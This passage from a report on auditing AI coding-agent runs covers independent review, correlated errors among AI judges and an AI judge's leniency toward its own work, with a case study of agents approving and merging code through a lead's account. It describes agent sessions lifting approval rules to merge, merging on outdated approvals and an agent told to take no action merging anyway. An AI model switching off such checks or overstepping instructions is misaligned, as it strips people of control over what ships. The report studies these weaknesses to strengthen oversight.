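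A log can also miss changes if it records the wrong measurement. The web-monitoring service that cut off long pages found 298 pages whose fingerprints had changed between visits, but 294 of them still had the same number of bytes. Even a complete, signed and witnessed log of page lengths would have missed those 294 changes.

### The agent's explanation

Even a complete record may bias its reader. A coding agent usually explains what it changed and why when it submits code. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue that this explanation *anchors* reviewers by setting their expectations of the code. Reviewers then tend to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of working out what the code does. Carlucci and colleagues don't attribute this to haste, writing that "a careful reviewer is still anchored".

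Carlucci and colleagues, from Oxford, SaferAI and elsewhere, used a safety engineering method that looks for accidents in which no single part fails. They applied it to a generic AI company built from public documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that examines an agent's session after it ends, so a warning may arrive after the reviewer has decided. Until then, the reviewer has mainly the code, the agent's explanation and the developer's endorsement, all from the operator's side.

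The argument is plausible, but nobody in the study watched reviewers at work. Carlucci and colleagues say measuring the effect would require operational data that only the developers have. The aider experiment offers some indirect support. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 only what had happened in a run, it repeated the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases, but it flagged all 14 when asked whether the record was faithful. People may behave differently from a language model, but a firm can easily take the precaution of giving the reviewer the original request and the code first, and withholding the agent's explanation until she has written down her findings.

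### Three questions for each record

For each record that a conclusion depends on, the auditor should ask who wrote it, who could have changed it, and which second record would reveal an omission. The outside accountant could fill in this table for the refund run:

| Record | Who wrote it? | Who could have changed it? | What would reveal an omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts | The harness on the developer's laptop | The developer, and perhaps the agents | The model provider's copies of the calls |
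| Test results | The test program, which the coding agent ran | The developer | A fresh run of the full suite by the finance systems team |
| Review report | The review agent, through billing-review | The developer | The provider's copies, which would include any discarded reviews |
| Approval | The code platform | The platform and the firm's administrators | The head of billing's own emails from the platform |
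| List of refunds paid | The billing system | Finance staff with access | The bank's list of payments |

The developer could have changed the first three records, so their agreement adds little evidence. The accountant should ask for the provider's copies before the provider deletes them, and the request should not go through the developer. If those copies show three review sessions and the transcripts show only one, the clean report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.14 instead of 2, under the earlier assumptions about the reviewer. If the provider kept no copies, she should report that the number of reviews cannot be determined because the call records are missing.

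## When the operator reviews its own run

In the refund run, the developer controlled both the coding agent and the review agent, so the firm's only review was a self-review, which reported no faults. Suppose the review missed a fault in how the script calculates tax refunds. A customer who bought three items at 99p each, with 59p of tax on the total, returns one of them. The remaining £1.98 carries 40p of tax, so the firm should refund 19p. The script instead takes 20% of the returned item's price and refunds 20p. A customer who returned all three items one at a time would get back 60p of tax after paying 59p.

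### Why an operator misses its own faults

The review may repeat the misreading that caused the fault. The coding agent took "tax on the total" to mean the total of the refund, but the finance department meant the total of the invoice. A reviewer with the same reading calculates 20% of 99p, rounds it to 20p, and passes the script. Calculating more carefully doesn't help, because the reviewer is applying the wrong rule.

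The operator also decides what the review covers. If a coding agent tests only full refunds, its summary will list those tests, with nothing to indicate that partial refunds went untested. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that a short summary of a long run can hide the step that mattered, and that the system that acted may also validate its own work. Its survey of 63 public papers and documents about agents found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37 but an independent validator in only 4. Some developers may have validators they don't describe publicly.

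Finally, the operator may have a reason to find nothing. A developer who reports the extra penny has to reopen the change and may miss a deadline. Giving the reviewer the finance department's request may correct a misreading, but it won't remove this incentive, which needs a different remedy.

### How often both miss the same fault

Ghanem and Al-Bander measure the overlap between two parties' mistakes with a correlation, ρ (rho). If the operator misses a fault with probability p_A and the reviewer misses it with probability p_B, then

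chance that both miss it = p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

The first term is the chance that two independent parties would both miss the fault. The second term adds the faults that they miss together because their mistakes coincide. Suppose each party misses 10% of faults:

- At ρ = 0, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1% of faults.
- At ρ = 0.4375, a value taken from a panel of AI models described below, both miss 0.01 + 0.4375 × 0.09, or about 4.9%.
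- At ρ = 1, both miss 10%, so the reviewer catches nothing that the operator missed.

Any fault left in the finished script is one the operator missed, so a review is best measured by the share of those faults the reviewer catches. That share is 90% at ρ = 0, about 51% at ρ = 0.4375, and zero at ρ = 1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate this catch rate for several kinds of AI reviewer. They assume that a certain fraction of each reviewer's misses come from components it shares with the operator, such as the model or the tools, and that the two always fail together in those cases. The last two columns below are calculated from their catch rates, assuming no false alarms and a 10% chance of a fault before the review.

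| Reviewer | Assumed share of misses in common | Catch rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean report | Chance of a fault after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and tools | 90% | 9.9% | 1.1 | 9.1% |
| Different version of the model, some shared tools | 70% | 29.0% | 1.4 | 7.3% |
| Another vendor's model and tools | 46% | 50.9% | 2.0 | 5.2% |
| Several vendors' models and a rule-based check | 5% | 85.9% | 7.1 | 1.5% |

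Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these catch rates from parameters they chose, and nobody measured them on real reviewers. They set the 90% and 70% themselves, derived the 46% from the panel of AI models, and took the 5% from an industrial safety standard for electronics. The 85.9% also depends on the rule-based check covering the fault in question. Otherwise, the catch rate may be no better than the 50.9% for another vendor's model.

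The same scheme can quantify reluctance to report. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches. With the same model and tools, the share of faults caught and reported falls from 9.9% to 5.9%, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.06. Even a fully independent reviewer, who catches 90% of faults, would give a ratio of about 2.2 instead of 10 if they reported 60% of those they caught.

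Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an operator's review of its own run contributes no evidence, a ratio of 1. That is probably too harsh as a general rule, because operators do sometimes find and report their own faults. But even at a ratio of 1.1, a clean self-review would barely change an outsider's mind.

### Leniency towards one's own work

Researchers call an AI model that scores or compares outputs a *judge*. Several experiments have tested whether judges are more lenient toward their own work, and the results depend a good deal on how they receive the work.

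Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate actions such as code changes and emails. The models rated an action either in a new conversation, where it was presented as coming from the user, or right after producing it, in the same reply or the next one. In one experiment, the actions were attempts to repair real software, and each project's own tests determined which repairs worked. When a working repair and a failing one were picked at random, the working one scored higher about 99% of the time with ratings from a new conversation, 92% with ratings from the next reply, and 89% with ratings from the same reply. The drop came mainly from higher scores for failing repairs.

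In another experiment, comments planted in the code had led the model to write something insecure. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve that code when the review followed the turn in which it wrote the code. This leniency mostly disappeared when the code came from another model, but longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce it. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. Where the code appears in the conversation seems to matter more than whether the model is told it wrote the code, so an operator can avoid most of this effect by starting a new session for the review.

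The 99% also suggests that a model reviewing its own work from a new session can do much better than the 9.9% catch rate in the table. However, the repairs were single changes in a simple setting, and Khullar and colleagues did not test long runs with many steps.

A new session may not remove a model's preference for its own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four developers answer 620 medical questions submitted by doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, shown in random order without the models' names. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight models did this, including those with some of the weakest answers. Revealing the names reduced the gap by about 0.09 of a position.

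Ansari and colleagues compared rankings of the same answer, so a model could not look biased just by writing good answers. But a gap in a model's medical knowledge may affect both its answer and its ranking, which would look like favouritism. Hiding the author's name would not fix such a gap. Whether the cause is favouritism or a knowledge gap matters less to an auditor than to the model's developer, since either makes a clean report on faulty work more likely.

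Other experiments give reason to doubt the size of the preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints picked from a common list, so no set carried its author's writing style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. With quality held equal, sets labelled as the judge's own got higher scores and sets labelled as another's got lower ones, regardless of who had picked them. Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that stated authorship had only a small effect, possibly because a label has less room to influence judgments of insecure code than of story constraints, which have no right answer.

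*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a judge may prefer its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard. It recommends checking how often the judge makes the same mistake when another model wrote the poor answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracted reference verdicts from the judges' scores to remove real differences in quality, and still found some self-preference. Self-preference is therefore probably real for some tasks, but simple score comparisons can exaggerate it.

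### Different models, same mistakes

A judge with no preference for its own work can still make the same errors as the operator. Extra judges then add less than their number suggests. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number of reviewers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding from Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, that nine AI judges are worth roughly two independent votes. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, mainly on deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For this task, Kohli used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent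 judges. On a second task, choosing the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was worth 1.99. The 0.4375 used earlier is the correlation at which nine judges are worth exactly two.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%. At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much evidence as about 2.6 independent ones. Kohli also found that asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

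Newer models' errors can overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. If an operator and a reviewer had that correlation and each missed 10% of faults, about 6% of faults would get past both, and a clean report would have a ratio of about 1.7.

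Neither study found that changing vendor helped much. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different families. Hossain and colleagues found 0.40 within Google's Gemini family and 0.42 between leading models from different companies. With 10% miss rates, the formula for joint misses gives catch rates of about 50% within a family and 55% across families for Kohli's figures, a far smaller gap than the one between 29.0% and 50.9% in the table. This comparison is weak evidence about a model reviewing its own work, because even the same-family pairs were two different models.

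A reviewer has to be good at finding faults as well as different from the operator, so a low correlation is also not enough by itself. The errors of leading models and of smaller, openly available ones had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five smaller models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

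The correlation between pairs of reviewers also doesn't determine how much a large panel would miss. For nine reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.4375 between any two, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that all nine would miss the same 4.64% of faults if some faults are invisible to every reviewer, but only 0.94% if faults just vary in difficulty. Two reviewers would both miss 4.94% in either case, so only a test with at least three could distinguish the cases.

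### From a fresh session to another person

Most firms have options between a review in the operator's own session and a review by an outsider. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared several of these options on 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced all 30 samples and planted the errors. The ratios below use the share of errors found, and would be lower if they accounted for false alarms.

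| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | Highest likelihood ratio for one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 1.4 |
| Same model, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 1.7 |

Moving to a fresh session did not help the same model find more errors. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), had claimed a clearer benefit, but its revised version withdraws part of that claim after excluding records that nobody could verify. The revised version still finds that a fresh session beats a second review in the original session, scoring 28.6% against 21.7% on a combined measure of errors found and false findings.

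In this experiment, a review in a fresh session and a single review in the original session did about equally well, whereas Khullar and colleagues found a clear advantage for a new conversation. Part of the difference may be that the errors here were planted and did not come from the model's own misreading of a request. For the same reason, self-review probably did better here than it would on the refund run.

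Pairing the original model with another vendor's model can help. One fresh-session review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by the original model found 64 (42.7%). The two reviewers in the mixed pair missed the same 65 errors. Independent reviewers with the same miss rates would have had about 54 misses in common, so the correlation between the pair's misses was roughly 0.31. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also warns that the records of the original model's reviews lack the raw output, and that an automatic matching program decided which errors counted as found.

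A fresh session is therefore an easy way to guard against leniency, and a capable model from another vendor may help further. With either option, a review that the developer starts and briefs is still a self-review, because the developer controls it.

A person who repeats a check from the original request shares none of the agent's model, prompts or tools. Ghanem and Al-Bander give such a person their highest grade for separate components, but they assign this grade by rule and did not measure the separation. They also cite Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 independently written versions of one program. Although the versions shared no code, they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because some inputs are hard for everybody.

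In Kohli's rough comparison, ten human labels on a sentence pair were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, while the nine models' labels were worth 2.2 to 2.5. This probably overstates the human figure, because the correct answer was defined as the one most people gave, so an error made by most of them would not be counted. A person also loses some of the advantage if she reads only the agent's summary, which may lead her to the same wrong refund of 20p.

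### When the operator reports a fault

A clean self-review is weak evidence that a run was sound, but a fault that the operator reports in its own run can be strong evidence, because the operator usually has little reason to invent one. Suppose 10% of runs are faulty, and the operator reports a fault in 20% of faulty runs and 1% of sound ones. A clean report is only about 1.2 times as likely from a sound run as from a faulty one (0.99 ÷ 0.80), so it lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 8.2%. A reported fault is 20 times as likely from a faulty run as from a sound one, so it raises the chance from 10% to 69%.

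Experiments by Khullar and colleagues offer some indirect support. When models rated their own computer actions, large shifts from risky to safe were five to ten times as common as large shifts from safe to risky. In one email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when rating it as its own action. A model that rates its own action as risky is therefore going against its usual bias.

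AI systems can also report faults that don't exist. If the self-review also reported a fault in 10% of sound runs, the ratio for a reported fault would drop from 20 to 2, and the chance that the fault was real would be only 18%. In Song's experiment, about three-quarters of the findings from same-session reviews matched no planted error, though some may have been real, unplanted errors. The auditor should try to reproduce the reported fault. In the refund run, that means returning one 99p item and checking whether the script refunds 20p.

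Even a confirmed fault is weak evidence about the rest of the run. A developer who admits to an extra penny on refunds may have missed a larger error in foreign invoices, or may hope that a small admission will end the questions.

### Better work is not independent confirmation

Developers can reasonably reply that self-review finds real faults and improves the work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a program, then either the same model or one from another vendor read it and submitted a final version. The reviewer could not run the code. Hidden tests decided whether each version was correct.

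| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, it fixed 21 of the 33 faulty ones, and its success rate rose from 71.6% to 84.5%. A firm that used GPT-5.5 would therefore have good reason to make it review its own work. Claude Opus 4.7 gained nothing from reviewing its own programs, and GPT-5.5's reviews made them worse.

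A customer with one of GPT-5.5's 116 self-reviewed programs wants to know whether that program is correct. Eighteen of the programs still failed after the review. The note "reviewed by its author" would appear on all 116, so it cannot help the customer tell those 18 from the other 98. The customer could reasonably start from an 84.5% chance of success, but that figure comes from the hidden tests that Xiang and colleagues ran, not from GPT-5.5's reports on its own work.

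The firm with the billing script should therefore keep self-reviews, including any faults found and corrections made, and file them as part of the operator's work. The auditor should enter "no independent reviewer" in the role table until another party examines the run.

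## When the operator approves its own run

Suppose the firm reassigns the roles for its next billing script. The head of billing chooses the second developer as reviewer and writes her brief, but the developer who ran the agents now gives the final approval. The record then contains an independent review, but nobody independent of the run decided whether to accept the script.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 runs are faulty, and the reviewer reports a fault in 90 of those 100. An operator who approves everything puts all 1,000 scripts into use, including the 90 reported as faulty. This removes a safeguard for customers but harms the audit much less, because the reports still identify the 90. If the operator had also written the reviews, most of those reports probably wouldn't exist.

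An approval can add evidence of its own, but only if faulty runs are less likely to get it than sound ones. For a run that already has a clean report,

combined likelihood ratio = ratio of the report × (chance of approval if the run is sound ÷ chance of approval if it is faulty)

In the example, the report has a ratio of 10, and 10 of the 910 runs with a clean report are faulty. If the operator approves all 910, the chance of approval is 1 for both sound and faulty runs, so the combined ratio stays at 10. If the head of billing instead recalculates a few invoices before deciding, and so refuses 4 of the 10 faulty runs and none of the sound ones, the approval has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, and the combined ratio rises to 16.7. The chance of a fault in an approved run falls from 1.1% to 0.66%.

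A reader who already has the operator's result learns nothing more from an approval that follows automatically from it. For example, a script that approves every change that passes the test suite will approve faulty changes that pass along with sound ones.

### What makes an approval count

An approval is evidence about a run only if another party had the power to refuse and made its decision before the change took effect, on the exact version that took effect.

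An approver's power to refuse depends partly on permissions, which an auditor can look up, and partly on habit, which past refusals help show. In the example, the careful head of billing refuses 4 of every 910 changes, so they would get through 500 changes without a refusal only about 11% of the time. An approver with no refusals in 500 may have been lucky, but more likely isn't checking much.

The timing of approval matters. Once the refund script has paid out the wrong amounts, refusing the run means correcting customers' accounts, which gives the approver a reason to let it pass. A careful review after the run can still find faults, but it doesn't count as approval.

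The version matters because one changed line can alter every refund. An approval of Monday's script is not evidence about a line an agent added on Tuesday. The grants in Zhao's email example avoid this problem by including a hash of the attachment.

### The approvals at Bashi AI

Bashi AI, the London startup where agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account, builds software that helps lenders analyse borrowers. It was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside accountant reports on how a company protects its clients' data. SOC 2 expects a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its software, but doesn't require two people to do this. Bashi chose to show that someone other than the author had approved each change. A change could enter *main*, the shared version of the code, only if a second account had approved it and a required test had passed.

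Manji, the technical lead of the three-person engineering team, ran many sessions of the coding agent Claude Code at once, mostly through one GitHub account. One session reviewed the engineers' changes and submitted approvals through that account, often with a script that approved only if every test on the exact version had passed. Another session ran the merges.

Manji studied all 786 pull requests that the team merged in the twelve weeks to 16 October 2026, and linked 657 of them to agents. To find out which merges had met the rule, Manji recomputed the result from GitHub's stored records. A merge met the rule if both of these were true:

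- An account other than the author's had approved the final version before the merge, and neither a dismissal nor a later review by the same account had replaced that approval.
- The latest run of the required test to start before the merge had also finished before it, on the same version, and had passed.

GitHub enforces a similar rule, but only where a team has turned it on. The recomputation doesn't depend on that setting, so it can find merges that GitHub didn't block. The table leaves out 63 routine updates by a bot.

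| Period in 2026 | Merges | Approved by a second account before the merge, on the final version | Met the whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into main | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, into other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Of the 18 merges that did not meet the rule's terms in the transition period, 14 received an approval afterwards and four never did. From 3 October, every merge into main met the rule, so an auditor with only GitHub's records would have had no reason to look further.

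Manji also searched about 2,240 transcript files from the agent sessions for commands that submitted approvals and merges, and matched each command to the GitHub event that followed it. A manual check of 15 matched approvals confirmed them all. From 28 September on, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests, not counting the bot's, and an agent session had submitted every one of those approvals. Of the 263 merges into main in the enforced period, 71 (27%) relied only on such an approval. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried an agent's marker, so one agent had worked on the change and another had submitted the approval, while GitHub showed one person approving a colleague's work.

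Anywhere from none to all of the 71 approvals could have been made without a human decision. GitHub records the approving account, and the transcripts show that a session issued the command, but neither shows whether Manji had read the change or told the session to accept it. Manji also didn't note which decisions the sessions made, so it would be a mistake to report that no human decided on the 71.

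That uncertainty limits what the approvals can prove to an outsider. Suppose the lead would refuse 40% of the faulty changes that reach an approval, and a session acting alone would refuse none. An approval then has a ratio of about 1.7 if the lead decided every case, 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8) if the lead decided half, and 1 if the lead decided none. A sceptic who cannot rule out the last case has no reason to use a ratio above 1. Sessions that reviewed the code may have caught some faults, but that would be evidence from a model's review, not from a second person's decision.

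In the 71 merges, the engineers controlled the sessions that wrote the changes and the lead controlled the session that approved them, so these were not self-approvals in the strict sense. But the record cannot support the firm's stronger claim that a second *person* accepted each change. The other 192 merges rested on an engineer's approval, and the lead's sessions had opened 185 of them. Those approvals may not have involved a person reading the code either. One engineer told Manji that agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, after which the engineer checks the findings and decides whether to post them. Transcripts from the engineers' machines were not available to confirm this.

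### Conditions, old versions and switched-off rules

An approver may approve a change on the condition that something is fixed first. On 16 October, one engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, so anyone counting approvals would treat them as unconditional. The lead's account merged both changes without the fix. Manji recommends putting conditions in a formal request for changes, which GitHub treats as an objection.

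An approval can also stay in place after the code it covered has changed. After 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 pull requests because someone had changed the code after they were given. All but one of the 84 pull requests received a new approval before merging. But the engineer who used review agents described re-approving an unchanged contribution as "close to zero effort", so a new approval doesn't always mean that someone reviewed the code again.

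GitHub dismissed old approvals only on branches the firm had protected, and the firm had not protected its working branches, the separate copies where agents prepare changes. On 14 October, an agent merged seven connected pull requests on such branches in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request in the chain, so the agent merged six of the seven on approvals of earlier versions. The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, then needed a new approval to enter the main branch, and an engineer gave one about 35 minutes later. That satisfied the firm's rule, but the records cannot show whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as the individual pull requests.

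The most serious weakness was that the lead's account could both approve changes and alter the approval rule. On 25 September, an agent session removed the rule for administrators, then merged nine pull requests with its helper sessions before restoring the rule. Four days later, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and reset the number ten seconds later. An approver can't reliably block changes if the operator can suspend the need for approval. Manji found no such change in the transcripts after 3 October, but transcripts don't include changes that a person makes on GitHub's website, and the firm's plan gave no access to GitHub's log of them.

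Telling agents not to merge is a weak substitute for removing their permission to merge. In August, a session told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests, and Manji found out only through a routine query.

The study covers one firm, and the enforced period lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to report and managed the two engineers who answered the survey. No auditor has assessed the evidence, and client confidentiality prevents Manji from releasing the transcripts. An outsider can reasonably trust the unflattering findings more than the flattering ones, because an operator's report of its own fault is strong evidence. The perfect score for merges into main would be more convincing if someone outside the firm had recomputed it.

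### Relaying a decision and delegating it

Manji's sessions sometimes relayed a person's decision and sometimes made the decision themselves, but both left the same record. An agent *relays* a decision when a person has already accepted a particular version and the agent only submits the approval. A person *delegates* the decision by leaving the agent to choose. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority with a set scope, an expiry date and a way to revoke it.

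In the refund run, the head of billing might test a refund and then tell an agent to approve version 7 of the script. That approval is as good as one the head submits personally, as long as the agent submits it for version 7. The head might instead tell the agent to approve any refund change that passes its tests and has a clean review. The agent would then apply a rule to results already on file, and its approval would have a ratio of 1.

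The head could also give the agent the finance department's request and have it try some refunds itself. The agent's approval would then be backed by a further review, overseen by someone other than the developer. The value of that review would depend on how many faults it catches that the earlier one missed, and agents with the same model may well miss the same faults. But if the head delegates the decision to the developer's orchestrator, the developer has approved their own run, even if the approval comes from the head's account.

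To show that an agent relayed a decision, a firm needs a record that the agent couldn't have written. A note by the agent that it acted "on the head's instructions" is part of the operator's own log, so it isn't enough. Manji suggests approval from an identity that no agent holds, which GitHub's settings can help enforce. A message from the head's phone that names the version would also work if agents have no access to the phone.

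A person may have made the decision behind an action recorded under an agent's name. Chung and Hassan found 54 merges by automated accounts among the pull requests they studied. In 33 of them, a person had completed a review first, so the automated account had probably only carried out the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person may have set them to merge automatically once the tests passed.

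### An approver who reads only the summary

The head of billing is separate from the developer and can refuse a change before it goes live. Suppose the head receives the exact version of the refund script, with a summary from the orchestrator saying that refunds now follow the new tax rule, the tests pass and the review found no faults. The summary would be the same whether the script refunds the correct 19p of tax or the incorrect 20p. A head who reads only the summary will approve in either case, so the approval has a ratio of 1 even though it meets all the conditions above. To add evidence, the head needs to look at something that would differ if the script were wrong.

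In public code projects, people rarely leave a record of having looked at agents' pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted reviews on 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, and compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects. The percentages in the first three rows are shares of all pull requests.

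| | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, shared projects | People's pull requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Some visible human review | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human comments that instruct an agent | 28.4% | 25.9% | 1.6% |

Within the same projects, people visibly took part in about 30% of pull requests, whether a person or an agent had written them, so the first column should not be read as showing that people neglect agents' work in particular. The kind of participation did differ. About a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions, such as telling the agent to fix a failure, which is closer to operating the run than to reviewing it.

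These figures probably understate human review in some ways and overstate it in others. Duma and colleagues count approval without comment as no review, even if the person read the change, but they count short remarks such as "LGTM" (looks good to me) as human review. Chung and Hassan note that a 30-second "LGTM" and a thorough review look identical in their data. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison by Khelifi and colleagues, who found that people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's. They also found that the median pull request in every group had no comment on a specific line.

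When people do review agents' work, they seem to read it carefully. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an experiment that tracked the eyes of 32 participants as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as a language model's. They gave the labelled code the same scrutiny as the rest and spent more time on it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human code. However, participants who know their eyes are being tracked are likely to be more careful than an approver with forty changes waiting.

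An approver who starts from a review agent's report may closely check the wrong parts of the run. In an experiment with 29 professional developers, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that those who began with an automated review concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They found more minor problems than developers who worked without it, but they did not find a greater number of serious ones or save time. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2024, but a better report could make people even less inclined to look elsewhere.

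In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people from outside the software industry to allow or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond them. Participants approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the others, so approval had a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 as evidence that an action was within the task. Approval rates varied a lot by action. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven allowed a public post saying the user was travelling.

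These participants saw a plain description of every action, including any amount or recipient, and had only 18 decisions to make. Nothing real was at stake, which may have made them more relaxed. Another group first wrote standing rules for what the assistant could do, and mostly chose to be asked each time. They then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, so writing the rules didn't make people stricter.

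Approvers often get less information than Yan's participants did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval showed a command but not its effect. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than from growing trust in the agent.

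The two engineers at Bashi AI both said their own reviews added little when they only read the changed lines, and helped when they tested the change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values. The head of billing could do the same without reading any code by returning one of the three 99p items and comparing the refund with the finance department's request.

### The case for removing the human approver

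*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that firms should drop human approval for most code changes because it is often a formality. Agents can produce hundreds of plausible lines with errors that are hard to see by reading, so people approve the code because it looks right and the tests pass. As agents write more, reviewers can't keep up, and the growing queue makes them rush. Monperrus proposes that independent agents review the code and that people step in when an agent is unsure or a change is risky. Named people would still approve code where the law requires someone to be accountable.

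Monperrus presents no new data, and the evidence on agents as reviewers is less favourable than the argument requires. Much of the paper's case for agents' ability to review comes from a benchmark in which they repair faulty software, which is a different skill from noticing that a change is wrong. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by agents and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Part of that gap could be because people choose to review the more promising changes. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that developers adopted 16.6% of agents' suggestions and 56.5% of people's. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in which agents' involvement was associated with faster decisions in some projects but not with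 better reviews. None of these figures measures how many faults each kind of reviewer misses, which matters most to an auditor.

Monperrus concedes that a model may overlook the kinds of fault its own family tends to produce, and suggests requiring several different agents to agree. That would help, though shared mistakes limit the gain. In the less favourable of Ghanem and Al-Bander's two cases, where all nine reviewers miss the same 4.64% of faults, unanimous clean reports would have a ratio of about 22, compared with 10 for one reviewer. Even the lower ratio is far more than an approver who reads only the summary can add, so Monperrus is right that replacing a nominal human approval with a real agent review can strengthen a record.

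The replacement works only if someone other than the operator controls the reviewing agents. Monperrus wants the agents to have their own signed identities and the power to approve or block a change, but a signed identity doesn't establish who wrote an agent's instructions. If the developer's orchestrator starts the agents and their agreement releases the script, the developer has both reviewed and approved the run. Another party, such as the firm's head of billing, would need to choose the agents, write their instructions and keep the power to change the rule for counting their votes.

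Monperrus also keeps human oversight for changes whose correctness depends on requirements no agent has access to. The refund script is such a change if the reviewing agents receive only the orchestrator's brief. If that brief repeats the coding agent's misreading of "total", any number of agents could agree that 20p is correct.

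## When the implementer writes the verifier

In the refund run, the finance systems team wrote the test suite before the agent started work, but coding agents often write both the code and its tests. Suppose the team's suite doesn't cover partial refunds, so the coding agent adds a test in which a customer returns one of three 99p items. The test expects a tax refund of 20p. The script refunds 20p and passes, but the finance department's rule gives 19p.

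### How a faulty script passes its own tests

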